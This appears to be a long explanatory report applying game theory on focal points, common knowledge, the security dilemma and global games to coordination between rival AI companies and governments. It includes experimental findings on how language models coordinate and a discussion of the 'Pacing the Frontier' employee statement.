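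People can coordinate even when the outcome is unequal. In a separate experiment, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng gave the same player the larger payoff whichever option the pair matched on. Pairs matched less often than when payoffs were equal, but more often than when each player preferred a different option, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. This suggests that an AI rule could become a focal point even if it preserves one country's lead, provided that the alternatives would preserve it too. Agreeing on one of two rules would be harder if each favoured a different country.

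Payoffs can distract players from a focal point even when each player knows only their own. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, ran games under this condition. The payoff information could not help players coordinate, but it still influenced their choices, and the cues that made one option stand out had only a small effect on how often they succeeded. AI rivals are often in this position, since each knows how much a rule would hold it back but can only estimate how much it would hold back the others.

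All of these players had to choose without negotiating. In a 2014 experiment that the survey describes, the same research group let players see and respond to each other's claims for 90 seconds. They rarely left money unclaimed and tried to keep the shares as equal as possible. Closeness influenced who got the larger share only when several agreements were equally good by those two standards. AI companies and governments can negotiate, so a conspicuous label may matter less to them than whether a rule wastes anything and how evenly it divides the burden.

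### Equality and shared culture

An equal split is often the most obvious agreement, but people can disagree about what should be equal. In experiments from the early 1980s, Alvin Roth and J. Keith Murnighan had pairs of players divide 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes had different values. Players usually agreed on close to 50 points each unless the one with the smaller prize knew the value of both prizes. Then agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, which gave that player more points. A limit on AI development raises the same question. A three-month pause is equal in length for everyone, but the leader may lose more from it than a company that is already behind.

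An equal split can also stand out less when people have contributed different amounts. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden divided four aces, together worth £10, between two players, and each player then demanded a share of the money. When each held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, only about half of the players in each position demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, in line with their contribution, but just 12% of those with three demanded £7.50. Another 24% of those with three demanded £6, apparently as a compromise. A developer that has contributed more computing power or safety research may therefore expect more than an equal say without being sure that others will grant it.

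Shared culture makes it easier to predict which of these standards another person will apply, just as shared habits made Grand Central an obvious choice for Yale students. A 2014 experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing asked participants from the United States and India to choose the same colour as a partner from three options. One colour gave both players the same amount, and each of the others favoured a different player. Without any prompt, participants chose the equal option most often. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt that drew attention to an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to prompts for the equal one. If officials in Washington and Beijing differ in a similar way, one side may need to explain a rule that it finds obvious to the other.

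Closer ties between the parties do not reliably help them coordinate. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) reports all three outcomes in pure coordination problems.

### From students to states and companies

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums, and it is unclear how far the results apply to parties who believe their survival is at stake. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tried payoffs from a tenth of the usual few dollars to three times as much, which is still far less than the value of a company or a country. Larger stakes made people more likely to choose the salient option when their interests were identical, but not when they conflicted.

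In a matching game, players who fail to coordinate both get nothing, whereas in an assurance game the side that holds back alone does worst. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, about 77% of the students claimed the one near their own base. If governments followed a cue equally often, that would be enough for a government that must be two-thirds sure the other side will hold back, but not for one that must be six-sevenths sure. The figure for governments could well be lower, because the students had no safe option.

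The laboratory results may be too pessimistic about decisions made by groups. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that two people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff difference was small. But the members of each pair had the same interests, which may not be true of a government's defence ministry and its AI safety institute, or of a company's researchers and its sales team. Laboratory players also have no record of broken promises and no military secrets to protect.

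### Whether AI systems find the same points

Language models may advise these parties or act for them, so it matters whether the models would choose the same options as people. Aharon and colleagues put the 28 Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. Their main comparison uses seven, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

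When told only to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did, because people's tastes varied more. The models' advantage shrank when both groups were told to coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better than the mixed group of models. Models from a single family coordinated better than the mixed group. On the Nottingham questions, the larger Llama models scored 2.50 and the larger Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

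A high score shows only that the models agree with each other. One question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. After a hint to choose the most distinctive option, the models favoured Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With the hint, they scored 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario would not have matched a person choosing Florida. On another question, people overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models' most common answer was "win chocolate". Many models chose 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number.

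Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B to test how well people and models would coordinate. Compared with people alone, the coordination score fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The instructions may explain part of the fall, since they told the model that its partner was another language model. When a different prompt told the model that it and its human partner both came from the city, and asked it to consider what people there would want, the score fell by only 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. A government using a model to predict a rival's choice would need to specify whose expectations the model should consider, and even then it could not count on a human-like answer.

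More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose arbitrarily, for instance by taking the first option. With the cultural prompt and a high reasoning setting, it often chose 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, rather than 2000, the more natural choice for people.

The same model did better in a bargaining game with discs on a grid, where each player assigns every disc to one of the two players and both lose money if they disagree. Aharon and colleagues paired its choices with those of students from an earlier experiment. Two students earned about 51 points between them over ten games, while a student and the model earned about 61. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player earned a combined 66 or 76, depending on which side it played. The model seems to have handled the conflict of interest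 by cooperating, which is useful when the cue is as clear as distance on a grid. In another test, models predicted where missing hikers had ended up. Prompting them to think about salient places improved their predictions only for hikers who had ended up near one. The Llama and Qwen models in the main comparison date from 2024, so these results may not hold for newer systems.

A party may also recognise the cooperative option but be unwilling to choose it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including military escalation and election manipulation, each based on a standard game. On average, the models chose the action that was best for the players as a group in 80% of coordination games but only 57% of stag hunts, which is too low for a party that needs to be two-thirds sure of cooperation. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 70% of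 the stag hunts and DeepSeek V3.2 in 26%, so an American official and a Chinese official who consulted different models about the same situation could receive opposite advice.

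## How common knowledge is created

Two rivals may each see the same option as the obvious one and still not act on it, because neither knows whether the other has noticed it too. They could tell each other privately, but this is less reliable than it seems when messages can get lost and a mistake could do serious harm.

### The limits of private messages

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes a version in which two separated divisions of an army can defeat an enemy if they attack together, but the enemy would rout either one alone. Suppose one general sends a messenger with a plan to attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know the messenger arrived and won't risk attacking.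 So the second general sends a confirmation. If it arrives, the first general knows that the second received the plan, but the second doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so can't be sure the first will attack. If the first general then confirms receipt, the first can't tell whether that message arrived, and so has the same doubt about the second.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, give a short proof that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some number could, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and if it didn't, too few messages got through to make attacking safe. The sender therefore doesn't attack, which contradicts the assumption that this number of messages guarantees a joint attack.

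In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this problem into the electronic mail game, which adds probabilities. Two AI companies could face a similar game. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of model is dangerous, and only the first company finds out whether it is. If the model is safe, each company does best by releasing it, whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, each company gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs from the earlier assurance game, so a company must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does the same.

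When the model is dangerous, the first company's computer automatically emails the second's, which automatically confirms. The first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. The companies then decide, each knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent.

- If the second company has received nothing, the model is almost certainly safe. There is only about a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous and the warning failed to arrive. The second company releases.
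- If the first company has sent a warning and heard nothing back, either the warning failed to arrive (a 1% chance) or the confirmation did (0.99%). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case the second company releases. The first company can be at most 49.75% sure that its rival will hold back, so it releases too.
- If the second company has confirmed the warning and heard nothing more, it faces the same odds. Its confirmation probably failed to arrive, in which case the first company is releasing, so the second does the same.

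The same argument applies at every later step. On average, 99 messages arrive before one fails, yet both companies release a model they both know is dangerous. A more reliable network would not help, because when a company gets no reply, it is still slightly more likely that its own last message failed than that the reply did.

The result depends on how much confidence the companies need. If 25% were enough, both could hold back as soon as the first warning arrived, because the sender would be almost 50% sure the warning had arrived. Private confirmations are therefore least helpful to the companies that most fear being left behind.

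Who sends the messages also matters. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that two players can rationally choose the riskier and more rewarding option if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages rarely fail. In the AI example, a safety agency could send each company a separate warning, with a 1% chance of not arriving. A company that received one would be 99% sure that its rival had too, which is well above two thirds. The companies could then coordinate, whereas a long exchange of messages between them would not be enough.

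Executives and officials can also meet, and two people in the same room have no doubt about what the other has heard. But they still have to coordinate with people outside the room. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result also holds for larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. Six AI companies could all learn of a plan to pause through a series of smaller meetings without the plan becoming common knowledge among them.

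People rarely follow this reasoning to its end. Bolander and colleagues tested 802 participants with a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely choose the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely choose it either, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only completely safe rule is always to go to the office.

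The participants tried to meet even when they had very little shared knowledge and had already incurred heavy penalties for failing. Governments and companies may likewise act on a few private assurances. That makes cooperation more likely than Rubinstein's theory predicts, but it also means that one side may hold back because it is relying on an understanding that the other doesn't share.

### Why public events work

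Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies solve coordination problems because everyone present learns the same thing and can see the others learning it. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, note that Chwe also looks for ways to produce this effect among people who are not together, including advertising, the morning newspaper and a new regime's system of weights and measures. Few people want to adopt a technical standard that nobody else uses, so a prominent advertisement for a new one helps by letting each viewer know that many others have seen it too.

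In a 2014 experiment, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested how much publicity matters. Participants played butchers and bakers, who could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs and buns together for a larger one. Working together paid only if both chose it. The experimenters varied how participants learned that conditions were good. Kyle Thomas later gave approximate results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), as did Steven Pinker in a talk covered by the Association for Psychological Science in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

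| How participants learned | Tried to work together (Thomas) | Tried to work together (Pinker) |
|---|---|---|
| Privately, not knowing what the partner knew | 15% | 10% |
| By messenger, with some knowledge of what the partner knew | 50% | Just under half |
| By loudspeaker, with everyone listening | 85% | 90% |

The information about profits was the same each time, so the difference came from what participants knew about each other's knowledge. The loudspeaker rate of cooperation would be high enough for the earlier AI example, where a side needed two-thirds confidence, but the messenger rate would not. However, the players had only small sums at stake and no reason to suspect that their partners wanted to exploit them.

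De Freitas and colleagues studied how people recognise common knowledge without working through endless layers of belief. In one study, participants read stories, including one in which Edward sees a car crash. In the public version, his neighbour Sally is standing beside him. In another version, she learns from her roommate that he saw it. Participants then considered a statement with 18 layers of "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes". No one could follow it, but 63% agreed that it was justified in the public versions of the stories, compared with 23% when only one character knew about the other. In a second study using animated videos, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% for one that the two characters saw separately. People seem to treat an event witnessed together as common knowledge without checking each layer.

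The smaller figures show people making the opposite mistake, assuming that others knew things they had no reason to know. While designing the second study, De Freitas and Pinker, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar mistake about who knew what, and Huang caught it. A negotiator who has heard the same assurance in several private meetings could easily come to believe that everyone knows everyone accepts it.

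### Laws and announcements as focal points

Governments have an unusual ability to attract everyone's attention at once. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argues that this gives law an influence separate from its penalties. If a country had no convention about which side of the road to use, the government could create one by announcing "Drive on the right". Drivers would expect each other to keep right, so each would want to keep right too.

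McAdams extends the argument to disputes, in which the parties want different outcomes but all want to avoid the worst one. Schelling's example was a bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail. Each driver would rather go first, but they obey the hand signals to avoid a collision, so the bystander doesn't need the authority to punish anyone. According to McAdams, a law is often more influential than other messages because it gets more publicity, people regard it as legitimate, and officials may have a record of correctly predicting how people will behave. Private institutions can also create focal points, so a joint announcement by AI companies could work the same way.

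McAdams and Nadler tested whether a message that nobody enforces can settle a dispute. In their hawk-dove game, two players each chose to insist or give way. If both gave way, each earned $1. If only one insisted, that player earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. The game has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other gives way, and each player prefers the one in which they insist. The 95 students played about nine rounds, each time against a different opponent. Before each round, some groups received a public recommendation about who should insist, which the experimenters told them they were free to ignore.

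| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 51% |
| A spinner | 65% |
| A randomly chosen student | 74% |
| A student chosen for scoring well on a quiz | 76% |

Even a spinner influenced the players, though everyone could see its result was random. The quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the difference between the quiz winner and the randomly chosen student was too small to be meaningful. Players were less willing to follow advice to insist than advice to give way, but the recommendation increased compliance by a similar amount in both cases. They also rated opponents who followed the recommendation as fairer.

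If the two players chose independently, 76% compliance would mean both followed the recommendation about 58% of the time. That is much better than the control group's 26%, but a 42% failure rate would be alarming in a contest between nuclear powers. An announcement also can't help if one side would rather fight than give way, because the game then has only one equilibrium.

Hawk-dove resembles a dispute over which of two rivals should concede. The choice between holding back and racing is closer to the group game in an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter (2001), which McAdams and Nadler describe. The game was similar to an assurance game. The experimenters raised the payoff from the worse option by 20 cents and added a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment" for choosing it. The worse option's average payoff stayed the same, yet significantly more players chose the better one. Labelling the worse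 option as punishable may have changed what players expected of each other, although McAdams and Nadler note that some may have disliked the risk of a fine.

Who makes the rule can also matter. In a 2002 experiment by Tyran and Feld, groups of three decided whether to contribute to a shared fund, and keeping the money always paid an individual more. When a group voted for a small penalty for not contributing, contributions were three times as high as when there was no penalty or when the experimenters imposed the same one. McAdams and Nadler suggest that a vote for the penalty revealed an intention to contribute, since nobody planning to keep the money would want it. If they are right, AI companies would learn more about each other by voting for a rule than by having a government impose it.

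Nadler (2017) cautioned that law rarely influences people independently of their social context, and that group identity affects whether they comply. An announcement from Washington may create expectations among American companies without changing what Chinese companies expect of them.

### Can a promise prove anything?

A public promise to hold back makes it common knowledge that someone made the promise. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in some assurance games, listeners can't infer from such a promise what the speaker will do.

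The earlier payoffs satisfy Aumann's condition. A company that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it gains 1 by persuading the rival to hold back. A company that intends to hold back gains even more, since its payoff rises from 0 to 4. Both would therefore make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. If the rival thought cooperation was 50% likely before the promise, it should still think so afterwards and race.

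This objection applies only to some assurance games. If a racing company got a payoff of 2 whatever its rival did, it would gain nothing by lying. In an AI race, however, a company or country that races usually prefers its rival to hold back, because that gives it a head start. The same is true in the RAND model and in Katzke and Futerman's payoff table.

The main reply is that a company that has not yet decided whether to race has a reason to keep its promise if it expects its rival to trust it. It gets 4 by keeping its word and only 3 by racing. Aumann objects that the rival first needs a reason to trust the company. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reports that the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work in practice.

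Charness tested this by letting one player send the other a message. Without messages, players chose the risky cooperative option 35% of the time. When the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, a message announcing cooperation led to cooperative choices 94% of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the receiver knew the sender had chosen an action before writing the message. The prospect of being trusted can no longer influence a sender who has already decided, so the promise looks like an attempt to manipulate the receiver. Schlag and Vida (2015) also treat talk about future plans and talk about past actions separately in their theory of credible communication.

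The timing of a promise could therefore matter in AI. A company's promise to limit its next training run is more believable if the company makes it before committing money and chips to the run than if the run may already be under way. But Charness's result does not settle Aumann's objection. In other experiments, messages helped less when players had a reason to care what their partners did regardless of their own plans, as companies in an AI race do.

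A promise becomes more informative if breaking it carries a penalty. In the example, a company that lies and is believed gains 1, so losing staff, customers or reputation worth more than 1 would make the lie unprofitable. The promise would then no longer be cheap talk, the term for statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

The July 2026 employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a recent attempt to create common knowledge among rival companies. It describes AI's benefits as possible but not guaranteed. It says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, it argues, but the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't yet exist. The signatories ask the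 US government to back international work on these technical and governance tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary".

Many of the signatories hold senior positions at competing companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's combined. Anthropic and OpenAI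 also endorsed the statement as companies. By early August, according to Simon Willison, it had 1,324 signatures.

The statement could create the common knowledge that John Schulman mentioned. Researchers at each company may already have suspected their counterparts elsewhere were worried. After July, they could see who had signed, and they knew their counterparts could too. Neel Nanda, a signatory at Google DeepMind, was glad that this was "consensus across labs". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had published probabilities for several possible AI futures, became more optimistic, largely because of the statement. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

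The signatures reveal much less about what the companies would do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed but that no company can risk slowing down alone. But companies could be unwilling to go first in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the statement doesn't show whether each would slow down if it knew the others would. Aumann's objection applies here too, because a company that planned to race would also benefit from encouraging its rivals to support pacing. An endorsement would be stronger evidence if employees were willing to resign or protest when their company refused to join a workable scheme.

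The statement also lacks a focal point. It doesn't specify what danger would justify slowing down, how much slower development should go, or who would check that developers had slowed down. About a quarter of the signatories on the 28 July list were anonymous, so rivals couldn't tell how influential they were. thezvi notes that xAI was conspicuously absent. The four companies with the most signatures are all American, so the list provides little information about Chinese developers.

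Some critics thought the wording too weak, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research. He called the statement progress but "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the security failures that companies already face or the destruction of humanity, and suspected that readers would assume the first while many signatories meant the second. This is a problem for common knowledge, because everyone can know that the others signed the same words without knowing what the others meant. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with different views of the danger support the same preparations. Soares would have asked for an option to "stop" rather than to "buy time", but thezvi thought that many people would then not have signed.

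Tim Fist, another commentator, observed that the statement neither specifies any interventions nor provides evidence that would convince lawmakers. thezvi thought including either would have been a serious mistake. Readers of the blog disagreed about whether the US government would respond. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that credible public statements give them cover to act. Another argued that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and doubted that this statement would persuade a government reluctant to give international bodies control over a key military technology.

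## How security pressure undermines coordination

Public statements can show rivals that they share a worry. But each rival still has to decide whether to race or hold back when it doesn't know what the other is doing in secret, and fear can push both to race even when both would prefer to hold back.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, measures that one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, so the other responds in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a large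 fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

Jervis expected the security dilemma to ease when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a foreign observer can't tell from outside a data centre which it is being used for.

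According to Jervis, the security dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other side doesn't. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it had time to respond once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and couldn't wait that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. In a similar American disagreement over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". A government that expects a rival's lead of a few months in AI to be decisive will, like Austria, think it can't wait until the rival's intentions are clear.

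Leaders make the security dilemma worse when they assume that others can see their good intentions. In 1949, a senator suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed and quoted a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. The opposite mistake, underestimating an aggressor's aims, can be just as serious. In the 1930s, British leaders believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started.

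A government can therefore understand the dilemma and still not know which kind of rival it has. Jervis recommended inspection, which gives warning of cheating, and dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects on one.

### How a small doubt spreads

Jervis thought that states fell into arms races partly because their leaders didn't understand the security dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that arms races can happen even when leaders understand it perfectly.

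In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds loses c, which reflects domestic politics as well as money, and gains a small advantage, μ, if the other doesn't build. A government that doesn't build while the other does loses d. For almost every government, c is larger than μ but smaller than d, so it would rather that neither built but will build if it is sure the other will. A few governments have a c below μ and build regardless of what they expect the other to do. Each government knows its own c but not its rival's.

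Suppose μ is 0.1, d is 12, and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Only 1% of possible governments always build. If p is the probability that the rival builds, a government does best by building whenever its cost c is below (1 − p)μ + pd.

- Since at least 1% of governments build, p is at least 1%. Building is then the best choice for any government with a cost below 0.22, which is 2.2% of them.
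- With p at 2.2%, the limit rises to 0.36, so 3.6% of governments build.
- The share reaches 25% at the tenth step and 66% at the fifteenth, and by the eighteenth it includes everyone.

Both governments therefore build for certain, although there is a 98% chance that neither is the kind that always builds.

Fear spreads this far only if enough governments have fairly low costs. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition, which requires that for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. In the example, each extra percentage point of fear persuades about 1.2% more governments to build. If the other 99% all had costs of at least 2, fear of the 1% would persuade none of them, and the process would stop there. The outcome depends less on the hardliners than on the governments only slightly more peaceful than they are.

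Openness by one side can be enough to stop the spread. If everyone knew that one government's cost was above 0.22, that government could safely hold back despite the 1% risk, and so could any rival that doesn't always build. Both building would still be an equilibrium, but so would both holding back, and a focal point could then help them choose restraint.

### When talk stops the spread

Aumann's objection applies to these governments too, since each gains by sounding peaceful. In this model, the simplest form of honesty, in which tougher governments admit they are tough, can't prevent the race. Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious arrangement that can prevent it, in which each government first calls itself a "dove" or a "hawk".

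Normal governments, for which building weapons is expensive, truthfully call themselves doves. Very tough governments also call themselves doves, because they want the rival to stay unarmed while they build. Governments between the two care most about matching what the rival does, and they call themselves hawks. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds weapons. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the normal governments hold back and the very tough ones build.

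The hawkish message separates the middle group from the doves. Fear spread from the hardliners to everyone else through that middle group, so two doves can now trust each other as long as very tough governments are rare. The table applies this arrangement to the example with μ at 0.1 and at 0.001. Without talk, both governments always build at either value of μ.

| Governments that always build | Both hold back | One builds alone | Both build |
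|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Talk prevents most of the races, but in the first row almost a quarter of meetings still end with one government arming against a peaceful rival. About 15% of governments in that row are very tough. Most of them would hold back if they were sure their rival would too, but they arm because they can't be sure. Some exploitation is unavoidable in this model, since governments that always arm have no reason to reveal themselves. Talk also isn't guaranteed to help, because there is still an equilibrium in which both sides ignore all messages.

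Baliga and Sjöström found historical examples of sincere and deceptive offers of restraint, and of hostile rhetoric that preceded cooperation. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish position and the arms race continued. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, without intending to keep it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. A Chinese or American leader who sounds peaceful about AI could therefore be sincere or deceptive, and one who sounds hostile may still be willing to show restraint if the other side does.

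Talk can't help if each side would be better off arming when the other doesn't, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. It also can't help if the danger comes from a faulty warning system instead of doubts about motives. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest are describing a large first-mover advantage. If they are right, fear is more likely to spread, and past a certain point talk will no longer stop it.

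### Why better private information can make things worse

Governments may also be unsure about something that affects them all, such as how dangerous advanced AI is. Global games model this kind of uncertainty by giving each player a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that this can eliminate one of the two equilibria that exist when players know the payoffs exactly, as economists had usually assumed.

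*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) explains the result with two investors, but the same payoffs can describe two governments. Racing has a payoff of 0. Holding back has a payoff of θ if the other side also holds back and θ − 1 if it races, so θ measures how valuable restraint is. If both governments know θ exactly, they both hold back when it is above 1 and both race when it is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game with a belief threshold of 1 − θ, and a focal point could help them.

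Now suppose that each government knows only its own estimate of θ, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.1.

- A government with an estimate below 0 races, whatever it expects its rival to do.
- A government with an estimate just above 0 sees almost an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0. Holding back would cost it about 0.5 on average, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to every estimate up to about 0.15.
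- Since a rival with an estimate below 0.15 will race, so will a government with one below 0.25. The limit then rises to 0.31, and eventually to 0.5.

The argument also works downwards from 1. A government whose estimate is slightly below 1 sees about an even chance that its rival is certain to hold back, which is enough for it to hold back too. The two arguments meet at 0.5, so the only rule left is to hold back if the estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below.

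If θ is 0.4, both governments would gain from joint restraint and can probably infer this from their estimates, but they will probably race anyway. Smaller errors make racing more likely, because fewer estimates will be above 0.5 by chance. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in two-player games with two options each, players choose the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink towards zero. In the earlier assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, that option is to race. A focal point then can't affect the outcome, because there is only one equilibrium.

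Morris and Shin reached a similar conclusion about speculators in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. Several outcomes are possible when the state of the economy is common knowledge, but a little noise in each speculator's information leaves only one.

Sufficiently precise public information can restore the other equilibrium, a result Baliga and Sjöström credit to the economist Christian Hellwig. Suppose both governments also read a public assessment that puts θ at 0.4. Each combines it with its own estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate.

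| Typical private error | Typical public error | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Two stable ones: almost always hold back, or almost always race |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | One: hold back only if the combined estimate is above 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | One: hold back only if the combined estimate is above 0.54 |

A focal point is possible only in the first row. In the other two, governments race when their combined estimates are near 0.4. In the third row, both intelligence services become ten times more accurate while the public assessment stays the same, so each government relies mostly on its own secrets and has to guess what its rival's secrets show.

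The second row shows that a vague public report can do harm. Without a report, the governments would hold back above 0.5, but a slightly discouraging one raises the limit to 0.73. If the same report had put θ at 0.6, the limit would have fallen to 0.27. Morris and Shin explain that public news has this disproportionate effect because each player also learns from it what the others have read.

Published safety tests could therefore help rivals coordinate in a way that secret intelligence cannot, provided that both sides trust the results. They would help less if the main uncertainty were about the rival's motives, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, because test results don't show whether Beijing or Washington would exploit the other's restraint.

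### What changes when AI becomes a security issue

Securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, which can include secrecy. It succeeds if the audience is persuaded, whether or not the threat is real.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American "speech acts" about AI, including executive orders, advisory reports, scientists' statements, and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together, and interpreted the passages in context. They distinguished language about threats, which identifies an enemy and calls for urgent action, from language about risks, which calls for precautions and continuing management.

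Official documents differed widely. The table shows the share of all coded passages in two of them, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

| Code | Executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Scientists' statements more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, though Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay presented China as the rival and said the "free world" needed protecting. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate helps explain the language it uses. They also suggest the party in power may matter, but they found too few relevant documents to be sure.

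The study can't show how common security language is in American debate overall, because its search for government documents targeted those that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. It also measures only what people said and doesn't track what governments then did. Its main value for understanding coordination is the distinction between a fear of AI itself, which two rivals can share, and each rival's fear that the other will build it first.

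Treating AI as a security issue can bring attention, resources and legal authority that ordinary regulation would struggle to obtain. It can even help other countries. A government worried about biological weapons might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect foreigners too. If the US government made companies guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against Chinese theft, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. National action may be easier to start than a treaty, and later negotiators can build on it.

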